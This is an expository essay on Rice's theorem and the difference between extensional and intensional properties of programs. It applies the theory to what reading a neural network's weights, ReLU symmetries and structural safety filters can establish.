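# Extensional and Intensional Properties: What Inspecting a Network's Weights Can Establish

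## What Rice's theorem says and why reading the weights seems to avoid it

Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, concerns questions about what computer programs do, such as whether a program ever returns a negative number or whether it returns the right answer on every input. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program. An AI system is a program too, and whether it is safe looks like a question about what it does. But its developers can also read every one of its weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, and people disagree about how much this helps.

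### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a finite text. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) makes this precise for Turing machines, the simple idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936 and that can carry out any computation a modern computer can. Each machine has a finite table of rules, which can be written as a string of symbols. The details of the encoding matter little, but having one allows a program to take the text of another as its input, as a compiler does, or as a universal machine does when it reads the text of any machine and reproduces its run step by step.

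A program run on an input either stops with an output or runs forever, so the function it computes may have no value for some inputs. Suppose a program receives a whole number n and searches upwards from 0 for a number whose double is n. Given 10, it stops at 5, but given 7, it never stops, so the function has no value there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* calls a function total if it has a value for every input and partial if it does not, though the usual phrase "partial computable function" covers any function of either kind that some program computes. Two such functions are the same when they have values on the same inputs and those values agree. Many different programs can compute the same function. For example, a program can double a number by multiplying it by 2 or by adding 2 repeatedly in a loop, and the two methods can't be told apart from their outputs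 alone.

An algorithm decides a property of programs if, given the text of any program, it always halts and correctly answers whether the program has the property. The property is decidable if such an algorithm exists and undecidable otherwise. Semi-decidability is weaker, requiring only an algorithm that halts and confirms the property whenever it holds, but may run forever when it does not. For example, "outputs a 1 on at least one input" is semi-decidable. An algorithm can run the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. It stops if a 1 appears and otherwise runs forever.

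### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Suppose some procedure always answers correctly. We could then build a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses the procedure to check whether p halts when given its own text as input. If p would halt, q loops forever. Otherwise, q stops. When run on its own text, q would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

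Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, although textbooks usually credit the result to it. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a program ever prints a given symbol, a question that is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

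Undecidability means that no single algorithm can answer a question correctly for every program. The answer may still be easy to find for particular programs. Some contain no loops and obviously halt. For others, it is very hard to tell whether they halt, even though the code is short and fully visible. *Universality and uncomputability* gives a program of about ten lines that tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture dates from 1742 and was still open when the chapter appeared.

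### The theorem

Rice's theorem extends this from halting to nearly everything one might ask about the function a program computes:

*For any set P of partial computable functions that contains at least one such function and leaves out at least one other, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the function that the program computes belongs to P.*

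Let φₑ be the function that program e computes, in some numbering of all programs. By Rice's theorem, for any set P of partial computable functions, the set {e : φₑ ∈ P} is undecidable unless P is empty or contains every partial computable function. In those two trivial cases, an algorithm can answer no for every program or yes for every program. A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function computed, so that any two programs computing the same function both have it or both lack it. All other properties of programs, such as the length of the text or the steps of a run, are intensional, and the theorem does not cover them.

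To see why the theorem holds, suppose an algorithm A could decide whether any given program outputs 0 on every input. We could then use A to find out whether a program N halts on an input x. We would write a new program M that, whatever its input, runs N on x, ignores the result, and then outputs 0. If N halts on x, M outputs 0 on every input. If N runs forever on x, M never outputs anything. Running A on M would therefore tell us whether N halts on x. No algorithm can determine that in general, so A cannot exist.

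The same argument works for any non-trivial property of functions, not just the one involving the number 0. Suppose that a program which never halts lacks the property (if it has the property, we use the opposite property instead). Let B be a program that has the property, and let M first run N on x and then run B on M's own input. If N halts on x, M computes the same function as B. If N does not halt, M computes the function with no values at all. M therefore has the property exactly when N halts on x, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide halting. We only need to write M's text and give it to the algorithm, without ever running M.

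Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for sets of whole numbers that a program can list one after another. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from such a program whether the set it lists has the property. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". He also found that the result does not depend on including programs that run forever on some inputs. It still holds for programs that halt on every input, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

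The theorem also implies that some properties are not even semi-decidable. If a property and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the property is decidable, because one can run the two searches side by side and one of them must stop. "Outputs a 1 on at least one input" is semi-decidable but, by Rice's theorem, undecidable. Its opposite, "never outputs a 1", is therefore not semi-decidable, meaning that no algorithm halts with a yes on exactly the programs that never output a 1.

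### What there is to read in a neural network

A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative number with 0. The result is the unit's activation. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. The weights stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while the activations depend on the input.

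A small network illustrates this. It takes two numbers, a and b, and has a middle layer of two units. The first unit computes a − b (its weights are 1 and −1), and the second computes b − a (its weights are −1 and 1). Each replaces a negative result with 0. The output unit adds the two activations, with a weight of 1 for each. For the inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0; for 3 and 5, they are 0 and 2. The output is 2 in both cases. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, and we can work this out from its six weights without running it.

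Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have billions of weights and more elaborate layers, but they work on the same principle. The system cuts a text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The forward pass ends with a probability for every piece that might come next. The system picks one piece, appends it to the text, and starts another forward pass. The weights were set by a training procedure called gradient descent, not by a programmer. It adjusted them in small steps until the outputs fitted a very large number of examples. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers therefore typically do not know how a model performs a given task.

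How much an outsider can learn about a network depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, a person can choose inputs, run the system on them and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a result would shift if each weight changed slightly), and it includes the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include some activations or the probabilities behind an output. For the distance network, a black-box tester can try as many pairs of numbers as time allows. A white-box tester can also read the six weights, or set the activation of the a − b unit to 0 and see that the network now gives wrong answers whenever a is larger than b.

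Mechanistic interpretability uses white-box access to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many practitioners assume that activations encode intermediate quantities called features, that successive layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly understand.

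Most of this work requires running the network and recording activations, but it is possible to do without. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines a setting in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, and compares the task to reading a program. The comparison is quite accurate, because the weights and a description of the layers together form a finite text that determines what the network computes, which makes them a program in the sense Rice's theorem requires.

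### Two quick arguments

People draw opposite conclusions from these facts, and both conclusions take only a few lines to reach.

Several authors have argued that Rice's theorem makes safety uncheckable. In their argument, a system is safe or unsafe because of what it does, including the answers it gives and the actions it takes, so safety is a property of the function the system computes. This property is non-trivial, since some programs are safe and others are not, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide whether an AI system is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the key premise in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* as "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code".

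Less formal versions of the argument also circulate, and some apply it directly to people or machines with full access to a system. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* discusses thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code to learn how it makes decisions. The post argues that no agent could do this reliably for arbitrary code, even its own, and asks what this objection misses. The blog essay *humility about the unknowable* applies the argument to interpretability research. It claims that if a network is capable of universal computation, no amount of extracting features or tracing circuits can guarantee a complete account of its future behaviour.

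The opposite argument starts from the fact that the weights are a finite list of numbers, which anyone with white-box access can read in full. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and many facts about a program's text are easy to decide. Gumbau Mezquita grants this, giving the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Someone inspecting a neural network can look beyond its inputs and outputs for a mechanism that would make it dangerous, or for one that keeps it safe, and this is a question about how the network works.

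Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the premise of this argument strongly. They write that researchers know a network's weights and architecture in advance and can compute its output for any given input. Researchers can also observe the network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point. Biologists have no comparable access to a living cell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a puzzle, because networks remain difficult to understand despite such access. But someone who looks only at the premise may well conclude that the difficulty can be overcome with time and effort, and that a theorem about input and output has no bearing on an object whose every part can be inspected.

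## Properties of the function, of the text and of the run

The two quick arguments imply different things about what Rice's theorem covers. The theorem applies to an exactly defined class of properties, and everyday phrases such as "what a program does" and "how it is written" do not quite match that class. A question about how a program runs can really be a question about its function, and no algorithm can answer certain questions about a program's text.

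### The definitions

The informal definition of an extensional property becomes exact when written as a condition on a property P:

*For all programs a and b, if a and b compute the same function, then P holds of a exactly when P holds of b.*

Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, states the condition slightly more generally. A function that takes a program's code and returns a number is extensional if it returns the same number for any two programs with the same input-output pairs. A property is the special case where the only possible answers are yes and no.

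A property is intensional if there are two programs that compute the same function but only one of them has the property. Intensionality is defined only as the failure of extensionality, so very different properties count as intensional. Abramsky calls intensionality a "loose baggy monster" for this reason, and asks whether anything positive can be said about it.

A syntactic property is an intensional property that one can read off the code, architecture or weights, such as the length of the code or the number of layers. A run property concerns the steps a computation takes, for example how many there are or whether a given unit of a network ever becomes active. Most run properties are intensional, but "halts on input 0" is extensional, because it holds exactly when the program's function has a value at 0.

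All of this depends on when we count two programs as doing the same thing. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) describes being intensional as working at a finer level than some equality chosen beforehand. At the coarse end, two programs are equal if one can replace the other in any context without an observable difference. At the fine end, they are equal only if their texts are identical. A computer virus works at this fine level when it searches its targets' code for patterns, regardless of what that code does.

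Whether a property of a language model is extensional depends on which function we say the model computes. We could choose the function from a text to the probabilities of all possible next pieces, or the function from a text to the single most probable piece. Two models might always favour the same piece while giving it different probabilities, so "never gives a certain word a probability above 1 in 1,000" is extensional under the first choice and intensional under the second. For software that runs continuously, such as an operating system or a browser, Abramsky points out that computer scientists have proposed hundreds of ways to describe such processes and to say when two of them are equivalent, and have not converged on one. Rice's theorem and the definitions above use the equality of partial computable functions.

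### Where the words come from

The terms "extensional" and "intensional" come from the philosophy of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, the modern discussion begins with an 1892 paper by the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but present it differently, and Frege said they have the same reference but different senses. Most true sentences stay true when one name replaces the other. "George knows that the morning star is visible near sunrise" is an exception, since George may not know that both names refer to Venus. A context is intensional if swapping names for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one.

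Rudolf Carnap supplied the words "extension" and "intension" and, in 1947, defined them precisely. The extension of a predicate is the set of things it applies to. Two predicates have the same intension if they have the same extension in every state-description, which is a complete specification of how things might be. "Human" and "featherless biped" in fact apply to the same beings, but they could have applied to different ones, so their intensions differ.

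Carnap's standard is too coarse for programs. Multiplying a number by 2 and adding 2 repeatedly in a loop give the same results however the world might have been, so his test would not separate them. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis later proposed a standard that does, identifying the sense of a formula with the algorithm for evaluating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two definitions of an even number. The first defines an even number as 0 or the successor of an odd number, and an odd number as the successor of an even one. The second defines an even number as 0 or the successor of a number that is not even. Both definitions pick out the same numbers, but evaluating them takes different steps, so on this view they differ in sense.

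Abramsky recounts how, in mathematics, the modern idea of a function as a set of input-output pairs displaced an older idea of a function as a rule. Computability theory needs both ideas, because a function is computable only if some process computes it, and the input-output pairs don't specify that process.

### The rewriting test

Frege's swapping of names has a direct counterpart for programs. To test whether a property is intensional, one rewrites the program without changing its function and checks whether it gains or loses the property. One such change proves that the property is intensional. Failing to find one does not prove that the property is extensional, which would take an argument covering every pair of programs with the same function.

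The rewrites have to be ones that clearly preserve the function, such as adding an instruction that does nothing. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, because "computes the same function as program b" is itself a non-trivial extensional property.

Containing a loop is an intensional property, because two programs that compute the same function can differ in it. Suppose a program doubles a number with a single multiplication. Adding a loop that counts to 10 and discards the count leaves the function unchanged, but the program now contains a loop. The property is also syntactic, and an algorithm can decide it by scanning the text.

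"Halts on input 0 within five steps" is an intensional property of a program's run. If a program halts on input 0 after three steps, adding ten idle steps at the start removes the property without changing the function the program computes. The property is easy to decide by running the program for five steps. Without the five-step limit, it would be extensional and undecidable.

A program "runs in polynomial time" if some fixed polynomial, such as 3n² + 10, limits the number of steps it takes on every input of length n. Adding a loop at the start that counts to 2ⁿ leaves the program's answers the same, but no polynomial limits its running time any longer, so the property is intensional. It is still undecidable, as the next section proves. In contrast, "computes a function that *some* program can compute in polynomial time" is extensional, because it refers only to the function. Adding slow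 loops to one program for that function does not change whether a fast program for it exists.

A program has the property "is the shortest program for its function" if no program with fewer characters computes the same function. Adding a comment to such a program lengthens the text without changing the function, so the program no longer has the property. The property is therefore intensional, and at first sight it concerns little more than the length of the text.

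### Why no algorithm can recognise shortest programs

Measuring a program's length is trivial, but comparing the program with all shorter ones is difficult, because one would have to know which of them compute the same function.

That alone does not prove that the property is undecidable, because there might be a way to avoid the comparison. The proof starts from the fact that shortest programs can be arbitrarily long. For any number k, only finitely many programs have at most k characters, and they compute only finitely many functions. There are infinitely many computable functions, so at least one of them has a shortest program longer than k characters.

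Suppose an algorithm S could decide whether a program is shortest for its function. We could then write a program Q that contains S and a number k. Q applies S to the programs longer than k, in order of length, until it finds one, m, that is shortest for its function. Q then runs m on Q's own input and returns m's output, so Q computes the same function as m.

Suppose Q's text takes 5,000 characters apart from the digits of k, and k is 1,000,000. Writing k takes seven characters, so Q has 5,007 characters, while m has more than a million. Q is a much shorter program for the same function, so m was not the shortest and S gave a wrong answer. If S is too long for these numbers to work, a larger k gives the same contradiction, because the number of digits in k grows far more slowly than k itself. Therefore, S cannot exist.

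The same argument shows that the property is not even semi-decidable. If an algorithm could merely confirm shortest programs, Q could run it on many long programs in parallel and use the first one confirmed.

A property that Rice's theorem does not cover may still be undecidable. Among intensional properties, whether a program contains a loop is very easy to check, but no algorithm can decide whether a program is the shortest one for its function.

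### What the theorem implies about structural checks

Rice's theorem does say something about decidable properties if one reads it backwards. A structural check is an algorithm that always halts and either accepts or rejects a program, so the set of programs it accepts is decidable. By Rice's theorem, no decidable property is both non-trivial and extensional. Hence:

*If a structural check accepts at least one program and rejects at least one, then there are two programs that compute the same function, of which it accepts one and rejects the other.*

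Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, describe Rice's theorem by grouping programs into classes, with two programs in the same class if they compute the same function. An extensional property holds for every program in a class or for none of them. By Rice's theorem, the only decidable properties of this kind are the one that holds for no program and the one that holds for every program. Any other decidable set of programs must therefore contain some but not all of the members of at least one class.

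We can even construct the two programs. Suppose a check accepts program a and rejects program b. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, lets us write a program that begins by obtaining its own text. Let e be such a program that then applies the check to itself and behaves on its input like b if the check accepts e, or like a if the check rejects e.

- If the check accepts e, then e and b compute the same function, and the check accepts e and rejects b.
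- If the check rejects e, then e and a compute the same function, and the check rejects e and accepts a.

The construction works for any check that always halts, however sophisticated, because e contains a copy of the check. Kleene's theorem is about programs rather than the functions they compute, and Abramsky remarks that computer science has made surprisingly little use of it.

Suppose a check inspects a program's code and is sound for an extensional property such as "never outputs a negative number", meaning that it accepts only programs with that property. If it accepts at least one program, and not every program has the property, then it accepts some program and rejects another that computes the same function. The accepted program has the property, so the rejected one does too. The check therefore rejects at least one program that behaves correctly.

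### Three networks for one function

A small example shows the same split in neural networks. With a single input x, and 0 in place of the other number, the distance network from the previous section returns |x|, which is x without its sign. Write ReLU for its rule of replacing negative numbers with 0. Here are three networks with one middle layer each:

- A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- B(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(2x) + 2 · ReLU(−0.5x)
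- C(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 5)

Network A has hidden weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. Network B has hidden weights 2 and −0.5 and output weights 0.5 and 2. For an input of 4, B's first unit has activation 8, which the output weight halves to 4. For −4, B's second unit has activation 2, which the output weight doubles to 4. Network C is network A with two more units. Each has a bias (a constant added to its input) of −5, so it is active only when the network's input is greater than 5. Their output weights are 1 and −1, so they cancel. For an input of 7, C computes 7 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 7.

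All three networks compute |x| for every x. They agree on some properties and differ on others:

| Property | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is never negative | yes | yes | yes |
| No weight exceeds 1 in size | yes | no | yes |
| Some unit is active only above 5 | no | no | yes |

"The output is never negative" is an extensional property, so the answer must be the same for all three networks. The size of the weights is a syntactic property, and it distinguishes A from B. The last property is a run property because it concerns what happens inside the network during a forward pass, and it distinguishes C from A. A black-box tester could not discover with any inputs that C contains units that activate above 5, because those units never affect the output.

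Whether a property is extensional or intensional does not determine whether to establish it by black-box testing or by reading the weights. As Abramsky notes, someone who can only call a program sees finitely many input-output pairs. A tester might try a million inputs on A without finding a negative output and still not have proved that there is none. Someone who reads the weights can prove it, because A multiplies each activation by 1 and adds the results, and activations are never negative.

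This short proof also gives a structural check that accepts a network with one middle layer if all its output weights are at least 0 and its output unit has no negative bias. The check is sound for the property "the output is never negative". It accepts A and B but rejects C because C has an output weight of −1, even though C computes the same function.

The rejection of C illustrates what Rice's theorem implies for programs in general, but the theorem does not make it unavoidable here. A ReLU network in which information flows only from input to output computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, and an algorithm can check whether any piece goes below 0. So "the output is never negative" is both extensional and decidable when only networks of this kind are considered. This check would accept all three networks, but it would take much more computation than checking the signs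 of the output weights.

### When equal functions force equal weights

Any ReLU network can be rescaled the way A was to produce B. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), and *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason rescaling a unit is harmless. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by c and its outgoing weights are divided by c, the next layer receives exactly the same numbers. B is A with c = 2 for the first unit and c = 0.5 for the second. Reordering the units of a middle layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and rescaling gives infinitely many versions of each.

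These changes, known as symmetries, keep the number of layers and units fixed. Network C has a different architecture from A. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes equivalence within one architecture from equivalence across several. People rely on equivalence across architectures when they prune or compress a network to get a smaller one that does the same job.

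An inspector can guard against rescaling by always setting c so that, for instance, the incoming weights of each unit have a fixed overall size. A and B would then look alike. For programs in general, no algorithm can convert every program into a standard form that is the same for two programs exactly when they compute the same function. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether a program computes the same function as b, which Rice's theorem rules out.

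Whether ReLU networks of a given architecture have any symmetries besides permuting and rescaling is a harder question. For networks whose units apply the smooth function tanh, mathematicians had settled much of it by the 1990s. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can flip the signs of all the weights going into and out of a unit. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, cite a 1994 result by Fefferman and Markel that the function of such a network determines its architecture and weights up to permutations and sign flips. (One has to leave out degenerate networks, since two tanh units can cancel just as the extra units in C do.)

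For ReLU, Phuong and Lampert proved a more limited result for architectures with at least two inputs, one output, at least two units in every middle layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. For each such architecture, there is a network such that any other "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function is a permuted and rescaled copy of it. Almost all networks are general in their sense. The definition excludes networks with certain coincidences, such as two units that compute multiples of each other. It therefore excludes A, whose units compute x and −x before ReLU is applied. A also has only one input, so the theorem does not apply to it.

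Phuong and Lampert's proof uses the creases in a function's graph, which are the places where its slope changes. The slope usually changes where a unit switches between inactive and active. With two inputs, the units of the first layer produce creases along straight lines. The creases of the second layer bend wherever they cross one of those lines, because the second layer's inputs change slope there. Phuong and Lampert construct a network with enough of these bends to show which creases come from the first layer. The position of a crease fixes the weights of its unit up to rescaling. One can then treat the second layer as if it were the first and repeat the argument. In network C, by contrast, the two extra units would each produce a crease at 5, but these creases cancel and do not appear in the function.

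Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), found that under suitable conditions this is often possible for networks used in practice too, up to permuting units and rescaling weights. One such condition is that the creases of any two units in neighbouring layers meet somewhere. Where the function determines the weights up to these changes, networks in the class that compute the same function share every property that survives permuting and rescaling. "Some unit is active only above 5" is such a property, but "no weight exceeds 1 in size" is not. A property that is intensional across all programs can therefore behave like an extensional one within a narrower class.

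In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) examine how narrow the class must be. They call any further way of changing the weights without changing the function a hidden symmetry. They prove that if every middle layer is at least as wide as the input, weight settings without hidden symmetries make up more than a negligible share of all settings. This complements Phuong and Lampert's result, which covers layers that never get wider. Neither result covers architectures that first widen and then narrow to fewer units than there are inputs, for example, and for some of the architectures not covered the question remains open.

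Hidden symmetries are not rare. A unit in a later layer may be inactive for every possible input, so that slightly changing its weights has no effect. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be active at the same time. The weight between them then has no influence on the output, because at least one of the two units always outputs 0. An inspector who found an unusually large weight there would learn nothing from it about the network's behaviour. The activations of a layer may also always satisfy a fixed linear relation, so that different weights in the next layer produce the same results. Or a later layer may erase distinctions that earlier layers have made.

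To estimate how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks. Functional dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) had already shown that this number varies with the weights, even within a single architecture. In the experiments, the probability that a network had no hidden symmetries fell towards 0 as the networks became deeper, and rose towards 1 as the layers and the input became wider together. The networks were untrained and of the simplest kind, so the figures do not carry over directly to a trained language model, which is both deep and wide.

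## Undecidable properties that are not about behaviour

The property "is the shortest program for its function" is intensional and undecidable. Its definition compares a program with all the others that compute the same function, but many questions about how a single program runs are undecidable too. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever executes a certain line, how its running time grows, or whether a given equation between its variables always holds at a certain point.

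A counting argument shows that most properties are undecidable. As Moyen and Simonsen point out, every set of programs is a property, and there are uncountably many such sets, so no list, even an infinite one, could contain them all. Algorithms are finite texts, which can be listed, so there are too few of them to decide every property. But this argument does not identify any particular undecidable property, and most of the sets it counts have no description that could be written down. An inspector wants to know about particular properties, whose undecidability must be proved separately.

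### Whether a program ever reaches a marked line

For any program N and input x, we can write a program M that, on every input, runs N on x, ignores the result, then executes a marked line and stops. The marked line sets a new variable, "flag", to 1, and nothing else in M reads or changes that variable. M reaches the marked line if and only if N halts on x. An algorithm that decided whether a program ever executes its marked line would therefore decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

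This M halts only if N does, so one might suspect that the question about the line is really a question about M's function. A small change removes the suspicion. Let T be a program that receives a whole number n and does the following:

1. It runs N on x for n steps.
2. If N has halted by then, it executes the marked line.
3. In either case, it outputs 0 and stops.

T halts on every input and always outputs 0, whichever N we put into it. But T executes the marked line on some input if and only if N halts on x. So even if we know that a program always halts, and know its output for every input, there is no general method for determining whether it ever executes a given line.

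We can find out whether T reaches the marked line on a single input by running T and watching. If T reaches the line on some input, we can confirm this by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it does. "Executes the marked line on some input" is semi-decidable for all programs in much the same way. Its opposite, "never executes the marked line", is not semi-decidable, because otherwise both properties would be decidable. Inspectors usually want to confirm a property of this second kind, that something never happens.

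The marked line can stand for any internal event, such as a variable taking a certain value, a call to a certain subroutine, or a write to a protected part of memory. Whether such an event ever happens seems to be a question about mechanism, and someone with the full code can often answer it. For example, no run will reach a marked line that executes only if 1 equals 2. But no procedure can answer the question for every program. Access to the code does not change this, because the algorithm in the proof is already given the whole text of M or T.

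The same problem arises in compilers with dead code, the instructions that no run ever reaches. A compiler can safely delete any dead code it finds. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, derive the undecidability of detecting dead code from a much more general theorem that also covers running time.

### How fast a program runs

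Rice's theorem does not apply to "runs in polynomial time" because that property is intensional. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends the theorem to such properties by grouping programs more finely than Rice did.

Two programs belong to the same group if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate, meaning that on all sufficiently long inputs, neither takes more than some constant multiple of the other's steps. Insertion sort and merge sort compute the same function, since both put a list in order, but for n items insertion sort takes about n² steps and merge sort about n log n, so they belong to different groups. A complexity clique is a set of programs that contains all or none of the programs in each group.

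Asperti's result is that no complexity clique is decidable except the empty set and the set of all programs. The proof follows the one for Rice's theorem but also keeps track of the cost:

1. Suppose an algorithm decides whether a program belongs to some other clique. Programs that never halt on any input all form one group, so the clique contains all of them or none. We can assume that it contains none, since otherwise we could use its complement, which is also a clique.
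2. Let B be a program in the clique. For any program N and input x, let M first run N on x, discard the result, and then run B on M's own input.
3. If N halts on x, it does so after some number of steps t, which does not depend on M's input. M gives the same outputs as B and takes about t more steps. If B takes s steps on an input, and s is at least 1, then s + t is at most (t + 1) · s. M's running time therefore grows at the same rate as B's, and M belongs to the clique.
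4. If N runs forever on x, M never halts on any input, so it does not belong to the clique.
5. The algorithm would therefore tell us whether N halts on x, which is impossible in general.

The number t may be enormous, but M takes those t extra steps only once per run, regardless of input length. If t is a million and B takes n² steps, M takes about n² + 1,000,000 steps, and the extra million hardly matters for long inputs.

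"Runs in polynomial time" is a complexity clique, because a constant multiple of a polynomial is still a polynomial, and so it is undecidable. Baldan and colleagues give sorting as another example. No algorithm can decide whether a program sorts correctly in about n log n steps. Nor can one decide whether a program's running time grows at most as fast as n log n, or at least as fast, even if we ignore what the program computes. The same is true for any other rate of growth.

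Polynomial running time is not semi-decidable either, which we can show by adapting the program T. On an input of length n, the new T runs N on x for n steps. If N has halted by then, T counts to 2ⁿ before it outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 0 immediately. When N runs forever on x, T never counts, so it runs in polynomial time. When N halts after t steps, T counts on every input of length t or more, so no polynomial bounds its running time.

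An algorithm that could confirm that a program runs in polynomial time could therefore confirm that N never halts on x. Halting is semi-decidable, so the halting problem would then be decidable, but it is undecidable. T again outputs 0 on every input whichever N we choose, so the difficulty has nothing to do with the function it computes.

The opposite property, "does not run in polynomial time", is not semi-decidable either. To show this, we can use the program M from the proof above, with a fast program as B. M runs in polynomial time if N halts on x, and never stops if N does not. Confirming that M does not run in polynomial time would again confirm that N never halts. So no general procedure is sure to eventually recognise every fast program or every slow one.

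### What a filter has to reject

Some properties depend on the function a program computes in some cases and on the program's text in others. One example is whether a program halts when given its own text as input. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text, so we can write a program that halts on its own text and on nothing else. Adding a comment to it gives a program that computes the same function but has a different text, on which it does not halt. The property is therefore intensional, and Rice's theorem does not cover it.

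Moyen and Simonsen published a theorem in 2019 that does. It applies to many ways of grouping programs, and Baldan and colleagues restate it for their own purposes. For programs grouped by their function, it comes to this:

*If a set of programs contains every program for one computable function and no program for another, then the set is undecidable.*

The set may include all, some or none of the programs for any other function. "Halts on its own text" meets the condition, because every program that computes the constant function 1 has the property and no program that runs forever on all inputs has it. Rice's theorem is a special case, since the set of programs with a non-trivial extensional property includes all the programs for some functions and none of the programs for the others.

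The proof reuses the self-referential program from the previous section. If a structural check accepted every program for f and rejected every program for g, we could write a program that computes g if the check accepts it and f if the check rejects it. The check would be wrong about this program either way, so no such check can exist.

Computability theorists call two sets of programs recursively inseparable if no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other. *Theory Recursive_Inseparability*, an entry in an online archive of formal proofs, credits the term to the logician Raymond Smullyan and traces the idea to J. Barkley Rosser's work on provable and disprovable sentences in arithmetic. It also proves a closely related version of Rice's theorem, for programs that list sets of numbers.

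The theorem has a direct consequence for safety filters. Suppose a company accepts programs from outsiders and wants to block a forbidden function f, for example one that returns a secret key on every input. It builds a filter that reads a program's code, always halts, and rejects every program for f. The filter may reject other programs as well. If there were some function g for which it rejected no program at all, the set of rejected programs would contain every program for f and none for g. By the theorem, this set would be undecidable. But the filter decides it, so there can be no such function g:

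*A structural check that rejects every program for one forbidden function also rejects at least one program for every other computable function.*

This includes harmless functions, such as the one that always returns 0. In fact, the filter must reject infinitely many programs for every computable function. If it rejected only finitely many programs for g, the company could add them to a list of exceptions. The new filter would still reject every program for f but none for g, which we have just ruled out.

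Rice's theorem alone implies only that the filter treats two programs for the same function differently, which could happen for just one unusual function. But a filter that blocks every program for even one function does this for every function it does not block entirely.

We can construct one of the harmless programs that the filter rejects. Let e apply the filter to its own text, then compute f if the filter accepts e and g if it rejects e. The filter cannot accept e, because e would then compute f. So it rejects e, and e computes g on every input. The text of e contains the instructions for f, but no run reaches them.

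A company might be happy to lose a program like e. The theorem does not imply that the filter must reject the programs a programmer would naturally write for g, and the filter can still accept many of them. But it cannot accept *every* program for some harmless function while rejecting every program for f. If the company requires the filter to accept every program for g, the same argument with f and g exchanged shows that the filter will accept some program for every function, including f.

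Sometimes one can even accept at least one program for every function one wants to keep. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) proves this for a property from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs using approximate descriptions of values. For example, an analysis might describe the inputs 1 and 3 by the interval from 1 to 3. Consider a program that returns 100 for the input 2 and 0 for every other number. It returns 0 for both 1 and 3, but the interval also contains 2, so the analysis can only conclude that the output lies between 0 and 100. The analysis loses nothing on a program that doubles its input. The outputs for 1 and 3 are 2 and 6, and the analysis gives the interval from 2 to 6, the smallest one that contains both.

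Whether the approximation loses precision for a given set of inputs depends only on the function the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies. Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can even list exactly the programs for which no precision is lost. But they also show that some decidable set of these programs includes at least one for each function with the property. A check that accepts exactly this set would reject many programs for which no precision is lost, but every function with the property would still have a program that passes.

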